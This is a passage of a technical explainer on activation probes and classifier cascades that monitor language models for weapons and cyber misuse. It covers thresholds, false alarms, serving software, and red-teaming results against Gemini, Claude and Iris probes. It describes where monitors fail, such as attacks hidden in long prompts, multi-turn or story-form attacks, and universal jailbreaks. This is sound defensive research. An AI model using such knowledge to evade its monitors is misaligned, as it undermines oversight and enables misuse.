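S = Σₜ exp(q · yₜ) (v · yₜ) / Σₜ exp(q · yₜ)

A probe can have several such pairs, called heads, and add their results. The monitor can keep the formula's top and bottom sums and add each new token's terms to them, instead of recomputing the whole formula at every token. EleutherAI started training with *q* at zero, which gives every token a weight of exp(0) = 1, so the probe begins as a plain mean.

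Long texts are a problem for attention too. In the example, the weighted average becomes positive only if a harmful token counts about 100 times as much as a harmless one. With the same 20 harmful tokens, a factor of 5 would be enough in a prompt of 500 tokens, but a prompt of a million would need a factor of about 10,000. A probe trained on short prompts is unlikely to learn such extreme weights because it doesn't need them there. This would explain why the attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 88% of attacks in very long ones. They describe its weakness as too many false alarms on long texts, but at the threshold they chose, it flagged no long harmless prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data cut the misses to about 1% but made training 22 times as expensive.

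Their MultiMax probe avoids dilution by letting each head *h* take its single highest score:

S = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ · yₜ)

Extra harmless text can raise this sum but never lower it. Suppose each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to cause a false alarm. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of causing one, and a prompt of a million tokens has a 63% chance. In practice, one version of MultiMax with 20 heads flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

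Kramár and colleagues therefore settled on the maximum of rolling means, which applies attention only within windows of ten tokens:

S = maxₜ ( Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ ), where *j* runs from t − 9 to t

Here aⱼ is the attention weight of token *j* and vⱼ its score. With equal weights, this is the ten-token average in the last row of the table. Learned weights protect less against a stray token. If the one at +8 gets 13% more weight than each of its nine neighbours, the window's average rises above zero. The design still worked well on long prompts, even though its training data contained none.

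The Iris probe uses a small recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers *u* from token to token:

uₜ = (1 − gₜ) uₜ₋₁ + gₜ cₜ

sₜ = w · uₜ + b

The network computes the candidate *c* and the gate *g* from the current token's features, and each entry of *g* lies between 0 and 1. If *g* were constant, the state *u* would be a moving average. Because *g* varies, the network can set it near 0 to keep a suspicious request in its state through pages of harmless program output, and near 1 to replace that state quickly when a refusal begins. The probe reads one layer, reduces its 5,120 numbers per token to 64 features, and keeps a state of 128 numbers. It has about 350,000 learned parameters.

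No single method of pooling activations across tokens suits every property. EleutherAI found that averaging over tokens worked better than using the last token on one collection of datasets and worse on another. Averaging is better for detecting a property of the whole text, such as its language, while some kind of maximum is better for detecting a short harmful passage.

### Harmless openings and harmful endings

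A monitor that can interrupt a reply needs a sensible score at every token, even if each training exchange has only one label. The obvious approach is to copy that label to every token and average the losses, but Cunningham and colleagues identify a problem with this.

Take two exchanges that begin with the same 80 harmless tokens about chemistry. One goes on to describe a weapon and the other doesn't. Since a token's activation doesn't depend on later text, the probe must give the opening the same probability *p* in both. Its loss at each opening token, added over the two exchanges, is

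−ln p − ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.5. Training thus pulls a harmless opening halfway towards an alarm. As a forecast, 0.5 is correct, because half of the training exchanges with this opening do end badly. But the operator wants to know whether the text is harmful so far, and in live traffic far fewer than half of such conversations would end that way.

One remedy is to count only the highest-scoring token. A harmful exchange then needs just one high score, and a harmless one needs all its scores to be low, so there is no pressure on the opening. The drawback is that each exchange trains the probe at only one position. Cunningham and colleagues chose something in between, a weighted sum of the losses at all tokens:

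L = Σₜ wₜ ℓ(sₜ, y), where wₜ = exp(sₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

These weights are the softmax of the scores. As τ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the highest score, and as τ grows, the loss approaches the plain average. Cunningham and colleagues used τ = 1. The table shows the effect on exchanges of 100 tokens.

| Exchange | Scores | Average loss | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless opening, harmful ending | 80 at −4, 20 at +4 | 3.22 | 0.02 |
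| Harmless throughout | 100 at −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless, with one false alarm | 99 at −4, 1 at +4 | 0.06 | 3.89 |

The first row has the scores a monitor should give, yet its plain average loss is high. Softmax weighting gives the 80 opening tokens only 0.13% of the weight combined, so they add almost nothing to the loss. The last row contains a mistake that would have blocked a harmless reply, which barely raises the plain average but makes the weighted loss large.

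At the start of training, all tokens have similar scores and so get similar weights. Tokens in the harmful endings appear only in exchanges labeled "harmful", so their scores rise first and they end up with most of the weight.

Cunningham and colleagues compute this loss on their smoothed scores, each of which is the mean of the last 16:

s̄ₜ = (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋₁₅) / 16

With the stray token at +8, the average is then at most (8 − 15)/16 = −0.44. A harmful passage at +5 brings the average above zero at its third token, so the delay is short. The moving average used in deployment stores only one number instead of the last 16 scores. On recorded data, each technique alone reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together reduced it most.

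Alfano and colleagues apply the same weighting within each chunk, with τ = 0.1, which is close to taking the maximum. They also treat the weights as constants when computing updates to the probe. Otherwise, training could lower the loss partly by shifting weight between tokens instead of correcting the scores.

He and colleagues found that probes trained with a loss that concentrates on the highest scores still raised false alarms on legitimate biology conversations full of technical terms, even with many near misses in the training data. They replaced the softmax weights with the mean of the eight highest smoothed scores, so that a single peak should no longer be enough to raise an alarm. They also added a penalty on how much the high scores vary, but only for harmless examples, because real harm may appear in separate places, for example in a request and again much later in the answer.

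For chemical weapons, the two changes raised their low-false-alarm version of AUROC by 2 to 3 points on three models. Their explanation for the gain is less certain. Each token belongs to 16 consecutive smoothing windows, so a single large enough spike can produce all eight of the highest scores. Requiring the eight windows not to overlap would test the explanation.

### Linear and more complex probes

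A linear probe needs comparatively little data and makes it easy to see how much each number contributed to a score. But it fails on the earlier example of two numbers whose signs match for harmful requests and differ for harmless ones. Squaring two weighted sums solves the problem:

h₁h₂ = ((h₁ + h₂)² − (h₁ − h₂)²) / 4

This equals 1 for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, turn the idea into a general classifier by adding higher powers to a linear probe:

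P(h) = b + w · h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · h)ᵏ

The power *k* runs from 2 to 5, and each power has 64 learned directions *u*. Training fits the linear part first and freezes it, then does the same for the squares and each higher power in turn. An operator can therefore stop after any power and still have a working classifier. The linear part is enough for clear cases, so only doubtful ones need the higher powers.

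Oldfield and colleagues tested this on WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them deliberately misleading. The table gives F1 scores in percent. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high.

| Model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
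| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial is best in every row, but its largest gain over the linear probe is 1.35 points. The test also limited what extra complexity could achieve, because Oldfield and colleagues averaged the activations over the prompt before classifying them. This doesn't affect a linear probe, since scoring the average is the same as averaging the scores, but a nonlinear probe can lose information because a combination of values that occurs at one token can disappear in the average. Kramár and colleagues instead apply their small networks to each token before combining the results.

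One can also use the polynomial to calculate how much each pair of numbers in the activation contributed to a decision. But as Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge, these contributions are spread over very many unlabelled pairs, so they don't explain the decision in a way a person could use.

In June 2025, Anthropic reported that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, while a detector made by retraining the model's final layers beat a classifier 25% of the model's size. Half a year later, Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported results for their linear probe, which read all layers and used smoothing and the weighted loss. On recorded attacks, it almost matched a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

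Whether a more complex detector helps may depend on the amount of training data. Cunningham and colleagues trained on a quarter of their exchanges and found that using more did not help, but Alfano and colleagues' recurrent probe kept improving up to a million labelled chunks, with no clear levelling off. With 10,000 chunks, it was no better than a small network that scores each token separately. With the full data, it was clearly better at locating harm (0.884 against 0.835) but only slightly better at ranking whole conversations (0.950 against 0.939). The comparison did not include a linear probe, so it shows the benefit of memory across tokens, not of nonlinearity as such.

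A sensible starting point is a linear probe with smoothing and a suitable rule for combining scores. A small network or a recurrent state is worth adding if there are tens of thousands of labels or the monitor has to follow long agent sessions.

### Choosing between probes on separate data

Anyone who tries many probes and reports the best test score will overstate how well that probe works, since some of the differences between scores are luck. The usual precaution is to fit the probes on training data, choose one using validation data, and use the test data only once, at the end. Alfano and colleagues compared 648 configurations this way, varying the architecture, layer, smoothing and training settings. They also kept related conversations in the same split so that a probe couldn't do well on the test by recognising a near copy of a training example.

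Validation data that resemble the training data can overstate how well a detector will work on new data. On Gemma 3, Oldfield and colleagues' linear probe scored 97.8 on validation data drawn from the training collection and 88.0 on the separate test set. This 9.8-point drop is more than seven times as large as any gain from the polynomial. Kramár and colleagues deliberately made their validation and test sets differ. For example, the ordinary harmless prompts in their test set were all about programming, while none in the validation set were.

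They also trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This typically lowered the weighted test error by only 0.003, whereas moving from a linear probe with a plain mean to the best design lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025. Most of the larger gain probably comes from the rule for combining scores, because the plain mean missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. The best of the 100 versions on the test data was often much better than the one they kept, which suggests that a more representative validation set would have helped them choose.

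## Setting the alarm threshold and adding a second check

A probe's operator has to decide which scores should raise an alarm and what the system should do after an alarm. Both decisions depend on how rare harmful cases are. When nearly all traffic is harmless, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

### A million exchanges

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A probe with 95% recall and a 5.5% false positive rate flags 95 of the harmful exchanges and about 55,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 580 is correct. If the service refused every flagged exchange, it would interrupt about 55,000 legitimate exchanges to stop 95 harmful ones.

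Suppose a text classifier then re-examines only the flagged exchanges and confirms the flag on 90% of the harmful ones and 0.8% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the probe | 95 | about 55,000 | 0.17% |
| After the second check | about 86 | about 440 | 16% |

The second check misses about nine harmful exchanges that the probe caught, but it removes more than 99% of the false alarms. To produce only 440 false alarms by itself, the probe would need a false positive rate of 0.044%, and its recall at that threshold could be much lower.

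The same calculation is shorter in odds. Each check multiplies the odds that an exchange is harmful by its recall divided by its false positive rate:

(100 / 999,900) × (0.95 / 0.055) × (0.90 / 0.008) ≈ 0.19

Odds of 0.19 to 1 mean that 16% of the final alarms would be correct. If harmful exchanges were ten times rarer, that share would fall to about 2%, even though both checks would be just as accurate.

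The 0.8% rate has to be measured on harmless exchanges that the probe flags. These tend to look more suspicious than average, so a classifier that wrongly flags 0.8% of ordinary traffic may wrongly flag more of them. Still, the proportions in the illustration are realistic. On live Claude traffic, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

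### One threshold for a whole session

As with the MultiMax probe, the risk of a false alarm grows with the length of the text. If the chance is *p* at each token and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor wrongly flags one token in a million, a session of 20,000 tokens has about a 2% chance of a false alarm. A service with a million such sessions would have about 20,000 false alarms.

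Errors at neighbouring tokens are unlikely to be independent, because the tokens share most of their context. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that without independence the rate per session can lie anywhere between *p* and *np*, which in the example is between one in a million and 2%. An operator therefore can't calculate the rate per session from the rate per token, and has to measure it on whole sessions.

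Alfano and colleagues set the Iris probe's thresholds based on the share of harmless sessions with any false alarm, because a single false alarm can interrupt a session. Requests and replies tend to get different scores, so the researchers first chose a separate threshold for each. They then shifted both thresholds by the same amount until at most 5% of the harmless validation sessions raised an alarm. On test data, the rate was 5.4%. Lowering the target to 1% reduced the share of harmful sessions detected from 94% to 80%.

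These rates apply only to traffic like the validation data, which deliberately included difficult cases. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, some of them a million tokens long. It flagged 19% of the harmless sessions from one vendor of simulated attacks, but that figure has a wide margin of error.

### How many harmless sessions it takes

Gao calculates how much data an operator needs to set a threshold with confidence. Suppose the operator sets it at the highest score among *m* harmless sessions, and wants at most a share α of future harmless sessions to exceed it. The threshold is too low only if all *m* sessions happened to score below the level that a share α of sessions exceeds. The chance of that is (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping it to 5% requires

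m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

This gives 59 sessions for a false positive rate of 5%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and 5,990 for 0.05%. The sessions must be independent, so ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten sessions.

Gao applied this approach to four datasets and found that a high AUROC did not guarantee useful alarms. A monitor that combined a probe with text features had an AUROC of 0.957 at recognising high-stakes requests, but it caught only 64% of them at the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate. That threshold was much stricter than intended because, with only 69 harmless cases for calibration, it had to be set at their highest score. The actual false positive rate on test data was 0.7%.

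The results were worse on AgentDojo, a test in which planted instructions are meant to divert an agent from its task. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts. Gao then grouped up to ten attempts at the same task into one case, and at the 5% setting the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which an attack succeeded. For two other monitors, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% and 20%. The chance of a rate that high would have been about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution.

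The last collection had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to set a threshold at 5% or even 10%, so the monitor raised no alarms. The experiments on agents used one small model and few harmful cases, so they can't establish how often monitors fail in practice, but they show that an operator has to check the chosen threshold on new data from the intended setting.

### A cascade with two thresholds

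The probe and text classifier in the illustration form a cascade, in which a cheap monitor checks everything and sends doubtful cases to a costlier one. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the probe's score *s*:

- if s ≤ τ₁, the system treats the request as harmless
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, the text classifier decides
- if s ≥ τ₂, the system treats the request as harmful

The illustration used only the lower threshold, τ₁. Adding the upper threshold, τ₂, saves some calls to the text classifier, but τ₂ has to be set very high. If 0.1% of the harmless exchanges scored above it, they would cause about 1,000 false alarms that the text classifier could not correct, because it would never check them. The text classifier also never checks exchanges that score below τ₁, so an attacker who can keep the probe's score that low avoids both checks.

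To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues sort prompts by the probe's score and start by using the text classifier to label all of them. They then use the probe instead at both ends of the ranking, labeling the lowest-scoring prompts harmless and the highest-scoring ones harmful. At each step, they extend whichever end adds less error per text classifier call avoided. Some steps reduce the error because the probe correctly labels prompts that the text classifier gets wrong. The operator can stop at the lowest error or at a fixed budget.

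An operator whose budget falls between two settings could switch between them at random. Kramár and colleagues advise against this when monitoring for misuse, because an attacker could resubmit a request until the random choice let it through. An operator who chooses the setting with the lowest error never needs to randomize.

### The Gemini evaluation

Kramár and colleagues tested probes and cascades on requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained on 3,175 prompts, nearly all of them short. Only 41 were multi-turn attacks, and none were long texts.

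The test data were much broader and included 33,132 ordinary short prompts, attacks that build up over several turns, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. To make long prompts, the researchers surrounded short requests with whole code repositories, up to about a million tokens. A harmful request could come at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

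The researchers set each probe's threshold on short prompts by minimising a weighted error. The weights were 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question. The text classifiers were Gemini models that gave a verdict directly in response to a fixed prompt. The table compares them with a plain linear probe that averages over tokens and with the researchers' chosen design, which takes the highest weighted average over ten-token windows.

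| Test data | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Selected probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| False alarms: short security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 25.5% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Missed: short attacks | 8.6% | 16.0% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
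| Missed: multi-turn attacks | 13.5% | 20.9% | 27.4% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Missed: long attacks | 6.1% | 13.4% | 55.4% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 33.9% | 41.8% | 42.5% | 47.6% |
| Weighted error | 2.04% | 2.21% | 3.71% | 2.64% | 6.18% |

Averaging made the linear probe miss nearly every attack in long prompts. Flash-Lite, the cheapest text classifier, missed more than half of these attacks. The selected probe missed 3%, fewer than any text classifier.

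Overall, the selected probe performed nearly as well as Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Compared with Flash, it caught more of the known jailbreaks but missed twice as many multi-turn attacks and twice as many attacks rewritten as stories. The text classifiers were only prompted, so training might improve them, although eight alternative prompts brought no significant gain.

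None of these detectors is accurate enough to refuse requests on its own in a large service. A million ordinary prompts would produce 7,000 false alarms at the selected probe's rate of 0.7%, and about 3,000 at Flash's rate.

The weights strongly affect these rates. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, the selected design raised false alarms on only 0.2% of ordinary short prompts, but it missed 17% of short attacks and 70% of those rewritten as stories. No test can determine the weights, so an operator has to choose them according to how much harm each kind of error does.

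Combining the selected probe with Flash gave a lower error than either alone. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of the two did better than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which corresponds to sending Flash about 2% of prompts. For the cascade with the lowest error, they give this share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, so its cost was between a twelfth and a thirty-third of Flash's. Using Pro instead of Flash as the text classifier gave worse results at every budget.

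The cascade's advantage over Flash alone is uncertain because the margins of error are wide and mostly overlap. The researchers also varied the thresholds on the test data for these results, which may make the cascade look slightly better than it is. The cost saving is much larger than these uncertainties. In deployment, the saving would also depend on how many prompts fall between the two thresholds, and attacks are far rarer in live traffic than in the test data.

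These findings informed Google DeepMind's deployment of probes in Gemini, but the error rates in the table come from test sets, not live use. Kramár and colleagues also warn that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### What the alternatives cost

A retrained copy of the guarded model's final layer can serve as a detector, instead of a probe or a separate text classifier. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared this option with several others. The copy takes its input from the layers below, so it reuses nearly all of the model's computation, while the original layer still produces the reply.

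The researchers trained each detector on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. They tested the detectors on about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 that people wrote to get past other safeguards, and on harmless prompts, many of them borderline. Their measure covered false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counted as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

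| Detector | Extra computation, as a share of the guarded model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 0.1% | Below the smallest separate classifier (0.6%) |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| One retrained final layer | 4.25% | Slightly above a separate classifier costing 25% |

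Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one. The compute figures for the probes without an added question and for the retrained layer are only illustrative, because the true figures depend on model details that Anthropic keeps confidential.

For a cascade, the cost per harmless prompt is

C = C₁ + f · C₂

where *f* is the share that the cheaper detector passes on. The costlier one here was a classifier as large as the guarded model, so C₂ is 100%. If the moving-average probe passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the total is 0.1% + 5% = 5.1%. With the retrained layer as the cheaper detector, it is 9.25%. The retrained layer generally performed better where the budget allowed it, and the moving-average probe was the best choice for totals below 5%. Either one reduced the cost of the full-size classifier more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance.

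Some cascades did slightly better than the full-size classifier alone, as in the Gemini evaluation. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the two detectors make different mistakes, so a lenient probe removes a larger share of the classifier's false alarms than of its correct ones. They did not test against attackers who target these detectors, who might find the probe easier to fool than the classifier behind it. That would erase the cascades' advantage.

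### What an alarm can trigger

The system can respond to an alarm by stopping the reply, pausing it while a text classifier checks it, or sending the case to a person. The right response depends on how often alarms are correct and how much harm a false one does. In the illustration, refusing every exchange still flagged after the second check stops 86 harmful exchanges and 440 harmless ones. This is worthwhile if preventing one harmful exchange outweighs about five wrongful refusals. If the system refused on the probe's alarm alone, preventing one harmful exchange would have to outweigh nearly 580 wrongful refusals. An operator might accept about five wrongful refusals to block instructions for making a weapon, but not to block rude language.

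A pause is the least disruptive response to a false alarm, since a legitimate user waits briefly and then gets the full reply, so it suits the probe's 55,000 false alarms. Human review takes much more work. At five minutes per case, reviewing all of the probe's alarms would take about 4,600 hours, while reviewing the 526 that remain after the second check would take about 44. Reviewers are also too slow to interrupt most replies, so review fits decisions that can wait, such as whether to suspend an account.

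False positive rates can also differ between groups of cases in ways that the overall rate doesn't show. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a text-based monitor wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall, but 14% of those involving the messaging service Slack. This result comes from only two false alarms, which is too few to draw conclusions about Slack, but it is a reason to measure rates by group. Gao did not measure the burden of review or the harm from wrongful blocking, which an operator would need to know before choosing an action.

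### Running a probe in serving software

Research code usually runs one prompt at a time. Commercial services use programs such as vLLM, which process tokens from many users together and change the mix at every step. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs probes inside such software.

The first task is to match activations to requests, since a mistake would stop the wrong person's conversation. Suppose one step processes the first 500 tokens of a new prompt and one new token for each of two replies in progress. Each layer then produces a single table of 502 rows, with no labels showing which request each row belongs to. The library uses the schedule for that step to assign rows 1 to 500 to the new prompt, row 501 to one reply and row 502 to the other. It repeats this at every step because requests constantly start and finish.

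The library also has to read the same numbers the probe was trained on. For Llama models, vLLM delays the addition that updates the residual stream, so a layer's first output is only what its feed-forward network contributed. A probe trained on the residual stream would give meaningless scores on that output, without any error message. Khatri's library performs the missing addition. On two tiny test models, its readings matched those from Hugging Face Transformers, a library common in research, to within 0.1%.

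The first of two ways to run a probe is inline, as part of generating each token. An inline probe can stop the reply, but it delays every token. The operator can set a time limit and choose whether the reply continues (failing open) or stops (failing closed) when the probe exceeds it. Failing closed is safer for dangerous material, though a technical fault could then cut off many harmless replies. In vLLM, a slow probe also delays every other request in the same step, and the model produces at least one more token before a stop takes effect.

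An asynchronous probe reads activations from a queue while the model keeps generating, so it can record or report a problem but can't stop the next token. If the queue fills up, the software has to discard activations or make the model wait. Khatri tested both options with a probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took per token. Discarding activations kept generation at full speed but lost about half of them, while making the model wait kept them all but halved the speed.

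With GPT-2 on a laptop processor, the library's overall effect on speed was too small to distinguish from normal variation. Eight inline probes, each a small neural network, added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the time the model needed. Khatri has not measured the overhead on the graphics processors that commercial services use. Those processors generate tokens much faster, so the same delay would be a larger share of the time per token. The vLLM version is still experimental and supports only one release of vLLM.

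In their own serving tests, Alfano and colleagues held back every token until the Iris probe had scored it, which reduced output by at most 8%. In a cascade, the few replies that the probe flags take longer, because the system can't release them until the text classifier has finished.

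## Detecting harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ is a cascade of a linear probe followed by a text classifier. Anthropic built it to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The published results include data from a month of live traffic and from a long campaign by people paid to break the system.

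### Constitutional Classifiers++

The probe scores every exchange while Sonnet 4.5 writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic fine-tuned as a text classifier. In the Gemini cascade, the text classifier's verdict replaced the probe's at this point. Cunningham and colleagues instead combine the two scores, each taken before the sigmoid:

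z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the alarm level is 0 and the probe gives a question about vaccine research a score of +3 because the question names several dangerous pathogens. If the text classifier gives it −5, the combined score is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6, and the reply continues. If the text classifier gives it −2, the combined score is 1.65 − 0.9 = 0.75, and the system stops a reply that the text classifier alone would have allowed.

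From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%, so roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a flag. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system would refuse, including any harmful ones it caught. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, but it could be lower. The deployment gives no estimate of recall, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

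To gather evidence on missed attacks, Anthropic paid people to attack the system, a practice called red-teaming. The red-teamers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a domain, and tried their strategies on eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions and each answer was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table compares the final system with three earlier ones.

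| System | Compute, relative to the first row | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

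The change from the first row to the second fixed a design fault, which was that a classifier that reads only the reply can miss harm that is obvious when read with the question. The remaining changes mainly reduced the computation needed. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at about 1% of the computation for serving Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for its first published system of this kind. The final system refuses about 500 queries per million, up from 360 to 380 for the two before it.

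The final system also has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but one vulnerability is too few to establish that it is more robust. If it were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade of two text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.74 vulnerabilities on average. The chance of finding at most one would be

e^(−1.74) × (1 + 1.74) ≈ 48%

Even at the rate in the first row, the chance would be about 12%. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but one person may send thousands of similar ones, so the real uncertainty is larger. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between campaigns. The results support the claim that the final system is about as robust as its predecessors while using a small fraction of their compute.

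Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No strategy got answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. No strategy did so against the cascade of two text classifiers during its own paid campaign either, but experts working outside that campaign found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The results of such a campaign may therefore understate what a well-equipped attacker could do.

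### Why the probe and the text classifier work better together

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the Haiku-based classifier with a smaller text classifier helped only modestly. Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's weights on the same exchanges they used for the test, which slightly favours the combinations. But for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, equal weights worked almost as well as the best ones, so the choice of weights can't account for much of the gain.

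Combining two detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose that each detector's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within the harmful and the harmless groups, and that harmful exchanges score 3 points higher on average. If the two detectors' scores have a correlation of ρ within each group, the standard deviation of their average is

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

The average still separates the groups by 3 points, so a smaller spread means less overlap. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold allows 0.1% false positives, the results are:

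| Detector | Spread of scores | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1.00 | 46% |
| Average of two, correlation 0.9 | 0.97 | 50% |
| Average of two, correlation 0.3 | 0.81 | 74% |

Adding a detector that is no more accurate than the first can thus raise recall by 28 points or by 4, depending on how similar their errors are. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the Haiku-based classifier ranked the recorded exchanges less similarly than the two text classifiers did. Together with the drop in successful attacks, this lower correlation suggests that the probe adds information that the text classifiers lack. The correlation alone would be weak evidence, since random scores would also correlate poorly with the classifier's.

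The likely reason is that the probe and the text classifiers use different information. Both text classifiers are language models that process the same text and learned from similar data. The probe uses activations from the guarded model, which must interpret a request to answer it. Anthropic also argues that attackers can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. This may be true of attackers who don't know about the probe, but it needs separate testing against those who try to evade it.

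### The Iris Cyber Probe

In the published tests, Reflection AI's probe for its model Beam was not followed by a text classifier, so it had to be accurate by itself. Alfano and colleagues compared it with three general-purpose language models, which received the written policy against cyber misuse and scored each chunk of a session from 0 to 100. The researchers set every detector's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data. The table gives the results on 6,282 test sessions.

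| Detector | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.1% | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.5% | 85.8% | 4.8% |

The probe beats Kimi K3, the best text classifier at this setting, by 20 points on single chunks but by only 1.5 points on whole sessions. Kimi K3 detects nearly as many harmful sessions but misses more of the harmful steps within them, especially those taken by the monitored model. It caught 84.9% of harmful requests, compared with 94.7% for the probe, and 67.5% of harmful assistance, compared with 92.4%.

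The probe's lead on chunks comes partly from flagging more chunks overall, including harmless ones. Comparing the detectors at equal false positive rates removes this effect, and the probe still leads, with a partial AUROC of 0.884 against 0.781 for Kimi K3.

The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on labels produced by the same procedure as the test labels, whereas the text classifiers had only a prompt describing the policy. A text classifier trained on those labels would probably do better. Still, the results show that a small probe can outperform a large language model that is simply prompted, using a tiny fraction of the computation.

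The order changes on isolated requests. Alfano and colleagues used 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones from CyberSecEval, a public test collection. The probe had the highest AUROC, 0.962, compared with 0.957 for the best text classifier. But all three text classifiers did better at false positive rates below 10%, with partial AUROCs of 0.877 to 0.893 against the probe's 0.867. At the thresholds from the earlier test, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash caught 74.8% and flagged 2.3%. The differences are small, but the text classifiers' advantage at low false positive rates matters to a public service, which can't tolerate many false alarms. The probe's training on long agent sessions may explain its weaker result, because it carries information across tokens and a single request has relatively few.

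The text classifiers also raised fewer false alarms, flagging at most 0.09% of the harmless coding sessions from real users, compared with 0.56% for the probe. However, they scored each session as a whole, while the probe could raise an alarm at any token.

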